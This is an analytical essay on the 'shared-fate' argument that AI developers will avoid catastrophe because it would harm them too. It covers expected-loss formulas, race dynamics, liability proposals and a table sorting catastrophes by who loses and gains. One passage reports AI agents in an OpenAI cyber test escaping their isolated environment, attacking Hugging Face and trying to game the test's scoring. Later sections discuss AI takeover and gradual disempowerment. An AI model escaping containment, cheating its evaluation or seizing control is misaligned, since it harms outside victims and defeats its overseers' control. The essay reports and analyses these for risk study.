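# AI catastrophes that would spare or enrich developers, and the limits of the shared-fate argument

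## What the shared-fate argument claims

According to the shared-fate argument, the people who build advanced artificial intelligence will take care to prevent an AI catastrophe because it would harm them too. A factory owner who drinks from the river has a much stronger selfish reason to keep it clean than one who lives far away, and on this view AI developers are in the first owner's position.

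The shared-fate argument concerns the small group of firms that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The best known of these frontier AI companies are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Developer" here means anyone who shapes or profits from their work, including founders, executives, investors and staff. The definition is wide because the argument depends both on who decides how much risk to run and on who gets paid for running it. A founder and a salaried researcher may stand to lose quite different things, so they need to be named separately where that difference matters.

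A catastrophe is an event or process that severely harms a very large number of people, by killing them or by taking away their health, livelihood or freedom. Extinction, the death of every human being, is the only catastrophe that by definition kills every developer. The phrase "existential risk", common in this literature, covers both extinction and outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose their say over the future. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a grant-maker's account of why it funds work in this field, lists misuse, accidents and harmful societal effects as risks that could plausibly reach the level of a global catastrophe. A catastrophe of that size could still leave many people unharmed.

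### Two statements of the argument

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019) contains one statement of the argument. AI Impacts is a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, and Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley. He gave an "extremely rough" 90% chance that advanced AI systems would not cause human extinction by working against people, even if the researchers most worried about the long-term future did nothing more. His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. He thought systems would fail in survivable ways before they could fail in fatal ones, and that researchers would correct the underlying fault instead of patching the symptom and redeploying the system.

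Shared fate supports the last of these steps. According to the interview's summary, Shah thinks the institutions developing AI will probably be careful because extinction would be "just as bad for them as for everyone else". Asya Bergal, one of the interviewers, asked whether competition would push companies to build more powerful systems despite safety failures. Shah thought this was "somewhat untrue". He rejected the comparison with nuclear deterrence, where a state benefits from being able to hurt the other side. With AI, he said, "if the destruction happens, that affects you too". He worried a bit that the United States and China might each believe that whoever built human-level AI first would win everything. But he expected much less risky behaviour even then, because extinction is worse than losing a race.

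Two details of the interview limit how far this argument applies. A note in the transcript restricts the discussion to AI systems that pursue goals other than our own, which leaves out harm from systems that do exactly what their makers or users want. Shah's example of researchers correcting a fault was unfairness in AI systems, where someone noticed the problem and a great deal of research followed. This example fits the shared-fate argument poorly, because a biased system mostly hurts people other than its makers, so the researchers presumably had another motive, such as conscience or professional interest. Developers also kept deploying AI systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because he believed the benefits outweighed the unfairness.

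Shah discussed these questions again on 4 December 2025 in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast. By then he was head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work; alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.) Speaking for himself, not Google, he still called catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and still expected people to foresee many of the problems and deal with them. He did not repeat the claim that companies will be careful because they would die too, but the conversation was long and mostly about other things, so the omission may mean little.

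Shah's view of how companies behave had become more mundane. He said that they do care about safety, and that DeepMind paid for a safety team without being obliged to. But a model such as Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it handles, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly upset the others. A company can therefore make only a few safety improvements at a time. Shah advised outsiders to model such a company as "apathetic", and to show it exactly what to do and why doing so would not hurt anything else it cares about. He also wanted expert outside auditors, who would not share the biases of company staff. This view is compatible with shared fate, but it is much less reassuring than the 2019 version.

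Matthew Barnett made the same argument for a different purpose in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He was replying to *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a post announcing a donor guide from the non-profit Founders Pledge. The condensed version of the guide claimed that big technology companies have an incentive to act irresponsibly because they would collect the profits of powerful AI while society suffered the harm, much as it does when chemical companies pollute rivers or large banks fail. It also claimed that competition would push even well-meaning firms to cut corners.

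Barnett disagreed. He granted that AI has negative externalities, meaning harms to people who did not choose the action that caused them, but he thought every technology has some and AI is unusual only in the size of its effects, good and bad. Developers would share any existential risk from AI with the rest of society, so he found it unclear whether they would have any incentive to race dangerously if they were fully rational and knew all the relevant facts. He thought the main danger was a "knowledge problem", because nobody can easily predict what will happen when AI spreads widely over a long period. Developers may act unwisely because they do not understand the consequences, even if their interests do not conflict with everyone else's.

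Externalities and knowledge problems need different remedies. For a large externality that outweighs the benefits, Barnett suggests a tax on AI development, or regulation with a similar effect. A tax makes developers pay for harm they would otherwise leave to others. For a knowledge problem, he suggests investigating how AI is likely to unfold. Neither remedy does much for the other problem, because a general tax doesn't help an ignorant developer identify which system is dangerous, and even good research gives a developer who is safe from the harm no selfish reason to stop.

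Barnett's reasoning is sound but incomplete, because sharing a risk does not remove the externality. A developer who dies along with everyone else loses their own life and the people close to them, but all the other deaths still fall on people who had no part in the decision. The term "existential risk" is also loose. In the 2019 interview, Shah mentioned a future in which people slowly hand over the economy to AI systems until they lose control of it, and he counted that as effectively an existential risk. It is much less obvious that developers and everyone else would be equally badly off in that future.

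### The argument in premises

Neither Shah nor Barnett lays the argument out in steps. Written out, it looks like this:

1. An AI catastrophe would harm developers.
2. Developers know that it would.
3. They value avoiding the catastrophe more than what they gain by running the risk.
4. They can act on that preference.
5. Therefore developers will take care to prevent the catastrophe.

Premise 1 requires that the catastrophe harm the particular people who choose how much risk to run, and soon enough for them to weigh it in their decisions. The harm must also remain serious after allowing for any protection they get from money, distance or medical care. A developer's exposure is the loss that developer would personally bear, and it limits the force of the argument.

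Premise 2 requires that developers recognise the danger while they can still avoid it. Leaders of the field plainly know about it in general terms. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superhuman AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects some of these leaders' statements. Shortly before co-founding OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, once put the chance of extinction within a year of something like human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation.

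A developer can estimate the chance of catastrophe and still not know whether the system now in training is the dangerous one. Shah's optimism in 2019 depended on warning signs. He told AI Impacts that if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, he would put the chance of doom at around 70%, perhaps more, though he stressed how little he trusted the figure. Everyone has the same stake in survival in that scenario as in the gradual one, but no one has the chance to notice the problem and fix it.

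Developers may come to take the danger seriously when they see AI systems improve. Google DeepMind used to survey its researchers about safety and ask what had changed their minds. Shah told 80,000 Hours that, with perhaps one exception, they all named some improvement in what AI systems could do, such as the arrival of GPT-4. If concern does grow with capability, premise 2 is fairly safe when dangers grow slowly and visibly, but doubtful otherwise. Shah and Barnett differ in emphasis here. Shah expects faults in AI systems to show up while they are small. Barnett also expects many chances to learn how to align AI before any system could overpower humanity, but he worries that we don't know what will happen to a whole society over decades, and testing one model at a time may not reveal much about that.

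Premise 3 requires that the added chance of catastrophe, multiplied by what the developer would lose, outweigh what the developer expects to gain. The gains include more than money. In an April 2024 entry in his running thread *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, Barnett (2020) wrote that AI could speed up medicine enough to reduce human mortality, and that this benefit is comparable in size to the risk of extinction. He did not think he would accept a rise of roughly 40 percentage points in the chance of extinction in exchange for a cure for ageing. But at the odds he considered realistic, he thought speeding AI up was plausibly a lot better than delaying it. So a person who would die in an extinction, and who thinks clearly about that, can still choose a good deal of risk for themselves and everyone else.

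The word "added" also matters. A developer who believes that AI will be built regardless sees almost no added danger in joining the race, so even a modest gain outweighs it. Elon Musk, who had earlier warned that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet until he realised it was "happening whether I do it or not". Finally, premise 3 assumes that developers regard extinction as bad. Nearly all of them surely do, although Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems by reward, has publicly asked whether it would be so terrible if AI replaced us.

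Premise 4 requires the people who see the danger to have the authority, time and technical means to respond. Shah said his team's role at Google DeepMind is advisory. He can raise a concern with his manager, who can recommend against a launch, but Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can overrule that recommendation. Companies also try to release a model as soon as they can after finishing it, which puts pressure on anyone who has to test it in between. 80,000 Hours' *Rohin Shah on DeepMind*, an earlier interview, adds that even if humanity knows how to align AI, managers at the companies still have to pick the right methods and have the practical skill to apply them. A company that does all of this can still only restrain itself, and the catastrophe may happen anyway if a competitor carries on.

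### Where the argument is strongest

Suppose developers have convincing evidence that a particular system, once switched on, will kill everybody within days. The founder's shares would be worthless, and the investor would have no market to sell in. A shelter would not help, because by assumption nobody survives. Winning the race would bring no benefit, since there would be no time to enjoy the lead. Even a developer with no conscience would leave the system off and want every competitor to do the same. The guide's comparison with a factory that pollutes a river is misleading in this case, because the developer would die along with everyone else.

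The argument holds in this case. It gives a real reason to expect selfish people to show restraint in the worst scenario, even without law or public pressure, as long as the evidence is strong and somebody in charge believes it. If the chance of extinction is 10% instead of near 100%, the decision becomes a gamble again, and the argument depends more on premise 3.

Premises 2 to 4 are also in dispute. The If Anyone Builds It supplement accepts that developers would die with everyone else, but argues that they build anyway because they are over-optimistic, have grown used to extreme risk, do not deeply feel the danger, or think their own contribution makes little difference.

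Even if that reply is wrong, and developers are well informed, sensible and free to act, the argument still needs premise 1, which may not hold for every catastrophe. Some catastrophes might harm millions of people and leave developers largely untouched. In others, the harmful process might also make developers richer or more powerful, so their self-interest would favour letting it continue. Barnett's remedy would not help much in such cases, because a developer who learned the whole truth would learn that the harm would fall on other people.

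## How much of a harm falls on the developer who causes it

Premise 3 of the shared-fate argument depends on how much a developer would lose in a catastrophe compared with what they gain by taking the risk. Someone who might lose a holiday home will take more risks than someone who might lose a child.

A formula makes the comparison exact. Suppose a developer is considering a risky step, such as launching a model before finishing its safety tests.

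- *p* is the chance that the step causes a catastrophe.
- *B* is what the developer gains if no catastrophe follows.
- *L* is what the developer personally loses in the catastrophe.
- *E* is what the developer personally gains in the catastrophe, for instance because rivals collapse or people come to depend on the developer's product.

On average, the step pays for the developer when

(1 − *p*)*B* > *p*(*L* − *E*).

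Now let *S* be what everyone together gains if nothing goes wrong, and *H* what everyone together loses in the catastrophe, counting the developer both times. The step pays for society when

(1 − *p*)*S* > *pH*.

*L* is the developer's exposure, meaning the loss that remains after any protection. Defining *L* as the most the developer would give up to avoid that loss puts life, health, family, wealth, freedom and influence in one unit. The formula assumes that developers know *p* and weigh each outcome by its probability, which nobody does exactly.

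### A worked example

The numbers here are illustrative, not estimates. Let the chance of catastrophe be *p* = 0.01, and let *B* = 1, *S* = 20 and *H* = 10,000. Three developers face the same step and differ only in what the catastrophe would do to them.

| Developer | *L* | *E* | Expected gain, (1 − *p*)*B* | Expected net loss, *p*(*L* − *E*) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed | 200 | 0 | 0.99 | 2.00 | Refrains |
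| Sheltered | 5 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.05 | Proceeds |
| Enriched | 5 | 20 | 0.99 | −0.15 | Proceeds |

Society would refuse in all three cases, because it expects to gain 19.8 and to lose 100.

The enriched developer expects a net gain of 1.14. If the chance of catastrophe doubles to 2%, the expected gain rises to 1.28, so this developer has no selfish reason to make the system safer, even if safety costs nothing. This is true whenever *E* is larger than *B* + *L*, because the developer then does better in the catastrophe than if everything goes well. A smaller *E* weakens the developer's incentive to be cautious but doesn't reverse it.

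The exposed developer makes the right choice here, but would not always do so. With *L* = 200, the step is worth taking for the developer until *p* passes about 0.5%, but for society only until *p* passes about 0.2%. At 0.3%, then, even this developer would go ahead against everyone else's interest. To agree with society at every value of *p*, the developer would need an *L* of 500, because *H* is 500 times *S*.

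So a developer can choose well without bearing the whole harm, as long as its own losses and gains are in the same proportion as everyone's. A developer with an *L* of 1,000 would be too cautious and would turn down some steps worth taking.

### Why someone who dislikes extinction may still risk it

*Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), written primarily by Katja Grace, argues that people with normal values can easily have reason to run a risk of human extinction. Most of the harm from extinction falls on others, so anyone who risks it for private gain will accept more risk than is best for society.

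One of her examples is a person who can either deploy the largest AI model so far or try to call the project off. This person believes that models will threaten humanity's existence at some scale, but gives only a 1% chance that this model is dangerous. They value the future of humanity a lot, but less than ten times as much as their career, so a 1% chance of losing it counts for less than a tenth of their career. Calling off the project would badly damage their career, which is a bigger loss to them, so they deploy.

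The example counts the person's feelings about humanity's future but does not separately count their own death, which would add to *L*. Many people would turn down a promotion that came with a 1% chance of dying within the week. But Grace expects that in many scenarios the catastrophe would come decades after the decisions that caused it. A sixty-year-old executive might not expect to live that long, so delay lowers *L* even if no one buys protection. People also commonly care less about strangers in the future than about themselves today.

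Like developers who believe that AI will be built regardless, ordinary users may see little point in holding back. If many people each believe that others will use dangerous systems enough to destroy humanity, Grace argues, even those who would have stopped the technology have reason to use it. (Her other example, a client who picks a cheap AI lawyer, concerns a slow loss of human control.)

### Counting only the added risk

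Barnett and Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, argued about how much of the harm developers would bear in the May 2025 comments on *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?*, a post arguing that building AGI is a choice. Barnett opened with a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which a social planner weighs faster growth in consumption against a one-time chance of extinction, and the same people enjoy the growth and face the danger. Barnett concluded that AI is not a tragedy of the commons, where each person gains by taking more while the others pay. In a catastrophe, he wrote, the companies would lose billions of dollars in equity as well as the lives of their staff. Higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs would also reach people outside the winning company. In his view, companies appear to race because they disagree about the odds of extinction and the value of growth.

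Jones's model can show what pace would be best for everyone, but it can't show whether competing companies would choose that pace, because its only decision-maker is a planner with no rivals.

Shulman, who wrote an early model of AI races with Stuart Armstrong and Nick Bostrom, replied that a company that expects a rival to run a given risk anyway counts only the risk it adds to what the rival would have run. He imagined a company leader reasoning that "if AI wipes out humanity I'm just as dead either way", while the gains from controlling powerful AGI go only to whoever is fast. So the leader takes a bit more risk to improve the chance of winning. Rivals then face a higher baseline risk and can repeat the calculation.

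An example using the formula shows how far this can go. Suppose the exposed developer, with *L* = 200 and *B* = 1, has a rival that is about to launch a system with a 10% chance of killing everyone. By skipping some tests, the developer can launch first at a risk of 10.4%. It faces a 10% risk regardless, so launching first adds 0.4 percentage points, an expected loss of 0.8. The expected prize is about 0.9, so the developer launches, even though no sensible developer would accept a 10.4% risk on its own, with its expected loss of 20.8. If the rival can then move first again by going to 10.8%, its calculation is almost the same. Two dozen such moves raise the risk from 10% to nearly 20%, and both companies would have been far better off if neither had launched.

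Shulman gave two reasons why the prize is large enough to drive this. First, some leaders fear what their rivals would do with AGI. He said that Elon Musk had helped found and fund OpenAI largely because Musk feared Google's leadership having that power. Second, falling behind can mean bankruptcy, because a company whose models are a few months behind may sell access to them at a loss while its competitors earn margins of 50%. He thought that most leaders who expect to build AGI would like a year or two for safety work as they approached it, but that competition keeps them from taking it.

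Barnett answered that Musk is unusual, and that Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft are conventional executives who want profit and market share. He accepted that being slightly ahead can decide between bankruptcy and enormous profit, and that companies may therefore take more risk than they would without rivals. But he doubted that the effect is big enough to make the best pace for society meaningfully slower than the actual one. Export controls, tariffs and regulation push the other way, and a large share of both the gains and the losses falls on the people who drive the work. (He also proposed a test, whether AI companies lobby for slower progress.)

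Barnett is building his own AI company, Mechanize, and says he stands to profit from it. He adds that he formed his core views on AI risk before he could profit much from them, and that he has argued for them publicly since at least 2023. His financial interest justifies checking the argument but doesn't justify dismissing it.

The best version of Barnett's argument requires only that developers gain about as much from AI as an average person and lose about as much in a catastrophe. Their private choice would then match society's, however small their share of the total gain or harm. That share can be tiny, since a company with 5,000 staff accounts for less than a millionth of the deaths in an extinction. Developers' losses do look typical in an extinction that kills everyone at once, but their gains from success don't, because a founder with a large block of shares gains far more than a stranger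 who gets a new medicine a few years early. That makes *B* unusually large for the people with the most say, and competition makes the part of *L* that they count unusually small. Barnett is right that better evidence about the risk would change behaviour, but a well-informed developer could still climb Shulman's ladder.

Companies have put a version of this reasoning in writing. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, reviews the safety frameworks that thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six, those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, explicitly or implicitly allowed for comparing a model's risk with that of competitors' models. Anthropic's framework at the time let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold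 without equivalent protections, on the grounds that the added risk would be small. Anthropic would also have to press for government regulation. OpenAI's framework had a similar clause, on the condition that the company announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

Guarding your model does achieve less if criminals can already get the same help from a rival's unguarded one. But Williams and colleagues note that a company can't easily tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well it is protected. Some harms also grow with the number of users, so another badly guarded model adds to them. Small increases in risk, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one without anyone noticing. One careless company could also lead many others to drop their safeguards at the same time. The brief says it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator that it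 may cut safety because a competitor has killed more passengers.

### When a shared loss drops out of the decision

In a formal model by Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a developer that deploys first adds nothing to its own expected loss from catastrophe. Two rivals, which Tan mostly thinks of as the United States and China, race to deploy AGI, and the winner takes everything. Let *π* be the chance that the system is safe, *V* the value of the prize, *I* the cost of the investment and *D* each player's loss in a catastrophe. The player who deploys first expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the player who lets the other go first expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so going first is better whenever *πV* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is. Without a rival, a player would deploy only if *πV* were greater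 than *I* + (1 − *π*)*D*. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because there each player deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. The range widens as *D* grows. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, is more hopeful. In its model, two countries choose simultaneously between a baseline programme and a faster one that spends less on reducing risk. If they think the costs of AGI are greater than the advantage of being first, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable as the costs grow.

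The results differ because holding back achieves different things in the two models. In Tan's model, a rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system, so waiting saves nobody. In the RAND model, two countries that both hold back get a less dangerous technology, so the shared loss gives them a reason to do so. Tan similarly accepts that if reliable monitoring showed the rival was years from deployment, the leader would again weigh the catastrophe. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) also see room for agreement. They call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which states that put survival first would do better to cooperate if each could trust the others to do the same.

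Exposure still matters in a race, but mainly because it affects who wants the race to stop. Tan assumes that both players would lose equally, but the losses cancel even if they are unequal, because each player compares two outcomes that both include its own loss. The size of the loss does matter when the players consider an agreement to halt. Suppose two equal rivals each have an even chance of a prize worth 1, and the race carries a 1% risk of catastrophe. If *L* is 200, each expects to gain about 0.5 and lose 2, so each would sign a treaty that bound them both. If *L* is 5, each expects to lose only 0.05 and would rather race, even if a treaty were easy to enforce.

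### Why liability cannot make up the difference

The law usually remedies harm to others by making whoever caused it pay. Damages would add to *L*, and they could deter a developer without covering the whole harm. In the worked example, the sheltered developer has an *L* of 5 and would stop if *L* rose above 99, so an award of about 1% of the total harm would be enough.

But if the developer is a company with assets worth 50, no court can collect more than that. Its *L* rises to 55 and its expected loss to 0.55, so the step is still profitable. Raising the award from 100 to 10,000 would not change this. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The company's shareholders are usually even safer, because they can lose only what they invested.

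*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman 2025) shows how far the damage from a disaster might exceed what a developer could pay. One estimate puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States at $16 trillion, while Hurricane Katrina did an estimated $125 billion of damage. A company that could pay for no more than Katrina's damage would cover less than 1% of the pandemic's. Victims would bear the rest, and the company would have no financial reason to prevent damage beyond what it could pay for. Liability deters even less given Shulman's point about bankruptcy, because a company that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind has little to fear from a lawsuit that would also bankrupt it.

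Under Friedman's remedy, if one frontier AI company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other companies would have to cover the rest. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, which regulators might estimate from its computing power, model size and revenue. American states already have similar arrangements, called guaranty associations, through which insurers cover the policies of an insurer that fails.

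The scheme would put pressure on the careless company only indirectly, through its rivals. In the version Friedman thinks cleanest, the careless company first pays everything it has, as it would today. But its rivals, if they too own 50 each, would now stand to lose up to 50 because of its launch, and so would have a reason to watch it and press it to behave. Friedman hopes they would agree on common safety practices and outside audits, and share tools for aligning AI, which no company has much reason to develop alone because others can copy them. They might also insure one another, as many large American law firms do, and offer better cover to members with better safety practices.

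Friedman discusses several weaknesses of his scheme. Companies might take more risks if they knew that others would pay part of the damages. Requiring the culprit to go bankrupt before the others pay limits this danger, but bankruptcy could destroy a company close to a safety breakthrough, or hand its staff and assets to a less scrupulous owner. He suggests alternatives, such as having the others pay only above a fixed sum, as a loan that the culprit must repay. The scheme works only if courts hold AI companies liable, since otherwise there is no excess to share. He also argues that rules based on a fixed model size go out of date when smaller models become dangerous. The same problem could affect a risk formula that uses model size.

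Pooling also raises the limit on what companies can pay, but doesn't remove it. Five companies that own 50 each could pay at most 250 towards a harm of 10,000. In an extinction, nobody would be left to sue or to pay.

Tan proposes that developers deposit a large sum with an independent custodian beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy AGI without a safety certificate from an outside body, even if nothing went wrong. He calculates that the deposit would have to be twice *D*, because the loss to society includes both players' losses, and concedes that nobody could post that much. Smaller deposits would still help, especially against disasters that people survive. He also proposes that the winner share the prize with the loser, which would weaken the incentive to deploy first.

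The deposit may not need to be so large. In Tan's equation, the developer loses it only if the system turns out to be misaligned, but in the scheme he describes, anyone who launches without a certificate loses it. A certain penalty can be much smaller than an unlikely one and deter just as well. The sheltered developer in the worked example expects to gain 0.94 by launching, so the certain loss of slightly more than 0.94 would stop the launch. If the developer paid only after a catastrophe, which has a 1% chance of happening, the penalty would have to exceed 94, but the developer owns only 50. Bankruptcy is therefore a much smaller obstacle when the penalty is collected before any catastrophe. The difficulty is then in issuing the certificate, because someone has to tell a safe system from a dangerous one before it is in use.

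Neither scheme deals fully with *E*, the developer's own gain from the catastrophe. If the gain is money, a court can at least try to seize it, and the company has more to pay its victims with. But a developer that gains power might have enough influence over the courts to avoid paying at all.

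## AI catastrophes sorted by who is harmed and who gains

A developer's losses and gains in a catastrophe, *L* and *E* in the formula, depend on the kind of catastrophe. In a forum post, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel distinguishes technologies that do harm because they fail, such as a bridge that collapses, from those that do harm while working as intended, such as a nuclear weapon that explodes over its target. He worries less about safety failures, because makers and users usually have their own reasons to fix them.

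### Why makers fix failures, and when they don't

Garfinkel starts with the example of aeroplanes. People fly only if the value of flying outweighs the risk of dying in a crash, so those who fly are better off on average, although a few of them die. However dangerous planes are, they don't make the world worse, because the passengers who take the risk also get the benefit. An unsafe technology can do great damage overall only if its accidents mainly harm people who don't use it, as when a virus escapes from a laboratory.

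Even then, Garfinkel expects the harm to shrink over time, except where a failure takes away our ability to change the technology, for instance by killing everyone early on. People have less reason to develop or use a technology the more unsafe it is, and he sees safety as largely an engineering problem that everyone has some incentive to solve. He finds it easier to see how a technology could make the world lastingly worse if it does massive harm to outsiders when it works perfectly, because its makers then have no fault to fix.

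A company whose chatbot deletes customers' files will lose customers, so it has a reason to fix the chatbot. If the chatbot writes persuasive messages for a fraudster, it has done what its user wanted, and the fraudster's victims can't pressure the company by leaving because they aren't its customers.

Safety failures can also harm outsiders. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke out of their isolated environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, mainly to learn how the test scored them and how to cheat it, according to an investigation described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news report. The attack fed a public debate about AI risk, which gave OpenAI a reason to fix the problem. But because the direct victim was another company, much of OpenAI's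 incentive came from how other people reacted.

One reader replied to Garfinkel that competition can outweigh the incentive to fix failures. During the Cold War, the United States weighed the risk of accidents against military strength when it decided how many nuclear-armed bombers to keep in the air. Several bombers crashed, including one in Greenland in 1968, though none of the crashes caused a nuclear explosion. Denmark, which governed Greenland, had good reason to want the flights to stop, but it couldn't build a safer substitute, and the United States ignored Denmark's declared nuclear-free zone. The United States eventually replaced the flights with missiles and submarines.

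The example supports both writers. The incentive to fix the problem did eventually work, but slowly, and only because no accident was bad enough to destroy the country that had to learn from it. The reader also doubted that safety is mainly an engineering problem, and pointed to disasters such as Chernobyl, where better management could have made up for weaknesses in the design.

Garfinkel accepted that competition can have this effect, but only when a technology is very valuable to each user and fairly safe for them, yet dangerous to others and slow to improve. Nuclear weapons meet these conditions unusually well, because they can prevent an invasion and are built to harm others. He found a permanent disaster from unsafe AI easiest to imagine if AI resembled a superweapon, and much less plausible if AI meant ordinary products that spread gradually. Shulman's account of the race has some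 company leaders already regarding AGI as close to a superweapon, which makes the reply stronger for frontier AI than for most technologies.

### How existing classifications divide the risks

Most classifications of AI risk go by cause. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) names four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, competition between companies or countries, accidents inside organisations, and AI systems that escape human control. Harms from the same source can fall on quite different people. Malicious use, for example, includes both a terrorist's engineered virus, which could kill developers, and censorship and surveillance that make a small group's power permanent. Competition includes both automated warfare and mass unemployment, the second of which might enrich the owners of an AI company.

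The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which had advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions, which include loss of control, are close to Garfinkel's safety failures. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy, which can come from AI that works well. These categories partly follow Garfinkel's distinction, but they still group risks by how the harm arises. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares risks by the strength of the evidence and the severity of the harm. It finds substantial actual harm from criminal misuse, whereas the evidence for catastrophic risks comes mainly from tests of what models can do and from expert judgement.

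Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify risks by who is accountable. They ask whether one group is mainly accountable for a harmful AI technology, whether that group expected a major effect on society, whether it expected a substantial risk, and whether it intended harm. If it did intend harm, they also ask whether it was acting for a state. The answers lead to six classes, which range from harm that many creators cause together to governments' use of AI as a weapon.

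In the class that Critch and Russell call wilful indifference, creators foresee widespread harm and allow it as a side effect of pursuing profit or influence. Their examples include pollution, misinformation and injustice. Of the six classes, this one best matches the case of a developer who gains while others suffer, but it is defined by what creators foresee and intend, regardless of what they stand to lose. It therefore also includes the leaders in Shulman's race, who knowingly accept a chance of extinction, though they don't want it and would die in it. It excludes a developer who sincerely expects a product to be safe, even if the product ruins other people and makes the developer rich. That case falls under "worse than expected", which includes the example of a popular product that creates problems and partially solves them only for its users.

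None of these schemes sorts risks by who bears the harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study from MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland, does cover this. Its 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk anonymously over three rounds and could revise their answers after seeing their peers' reasoning. According to the press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), they gave the most responsibility to governance bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI but considered AI users and the general public most vulnerable. An externality would produce this pattern. But a founder is also a member of the general public, so the comparison doesn't show how much of each harm a founder would escape.

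The MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks, says a little more about who gains. Its definition of power centralisation, which *Unmitigated?* (2026) reproduces, says that power and resources would concentrate especially among people who own or have access to powerful AI systems.

### Sorting catastrophes by what developers lose and gain

The sorting in the table below is this reference's own, and the ratings are rough judgements. The exposure column shows *L*, and the gain column shows *E*, which excludes developers' ordinary profits before the catastrophe. Delay is the time between the first serious harm to other people and serious harm to developers.

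| Catastrophe | Developers' exposure | Developers' gain | Delay before harm reaches them | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by AI | Total | None | Little | Everyone dies, so money and shelter make no lasting difference. |
| AI takeover that leaves survivors | High, unless the AI favours its makers | Usually none | Little | Developers lose control of the future along with everyone else. |
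| Engineered pandemic | Moderate to high | Small | Weeks or months | Anyone can catch a virus, but money may buy isolation and early treatment. |
| Infrastructure attack | Low to moderate | Small | Hours or days, if it reaches them | Developers need power and water too, but can more easily pay for backup supplies or leave. |
| Mass unemployment | Low for owners, higher for staff | Large for owners | Years, perhaps never | Money that employers used to spend on wages goes to the owners of AI. |
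| Seizure of power | Low for winners, high for their rivals | Very large for winners | Little for rivals, perhaps never for winners | Control of the state protects the people who hold it. |
| Degraded public information | Low to moderate | Moderate | Years | Companies can earn money from misleading content, while society's bad decisions reach them late. |
| Gradual disempowerment | High in the end | Large at first | Years or decades | Owners profit as AI replaces other people, until they lose control too. |

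An attack that cuts off power to a distant region for months could be a sparing catastrophe, one that leaves developers largely unharmed. Mass unemployment could be an enriching catastrophe, because the process that harms workers might also make a company's owners richer.

Garfinkel's distinction only partly predicts these ratings, because the shared-fate argument depends more on who suffers than on whether the system worked. If a terrorist gets an AI system to design a virus, the system has worked as the terrorist intended. But the virus may kill the developer's family, so the developer still has a selfish reason to restrict the system.

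The rows also overlap. An AI system might release a virus to take over, and gradual disempowerment might end in extinction. In Critch and Russell's story of a fully automated economy, companies prosper for years before even their own boards become unsure whether the companies still serve people. Developers who benefit from the early stages of such a process could still die at the end.

### A takeover that leaves people alive

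The hardest row to rate is a takeover in which AI systems seize control but some people survive. It is unclear whether a takeover would kill everyone. One argument for survival is that living planets may be extremely rare. An AI system that could mine a million dead planets would gain little by destroying the only living one, which might be worth far more intact. This argument is weaker if life turns out to be common. It also gives an AI system a reason to preserve only some life, perhaps in something like a zoo, and not necessarily all eight billion people. An AI system might also kill billions on its way to power out of indifference, for instance by provoking a nuclear war.

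Suppose survival is a matter of luck, and everyone, including the developer, has a one-in-ten chance of escaping all harm. The exposed developer's expected loss in the worked example then falls only from 2 to 1.8, which still exceeds the expected gain of 0.99, so the developer refrains. The developer would go ahead only if the chance of escaping all harm were above about 50%. Real survivors would lose a great deal, so the chance of survival would have to be higher still.

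If an AI kept everyone alive but made all the important decisions itself, founders and executives would lose more power than most people because they had more to begin with. Someone who never had much say over the economy might notice less difference. But a developer who cared little about influence would lose little if life remained comfortable, so a rating of "high" would be wrong for that person.

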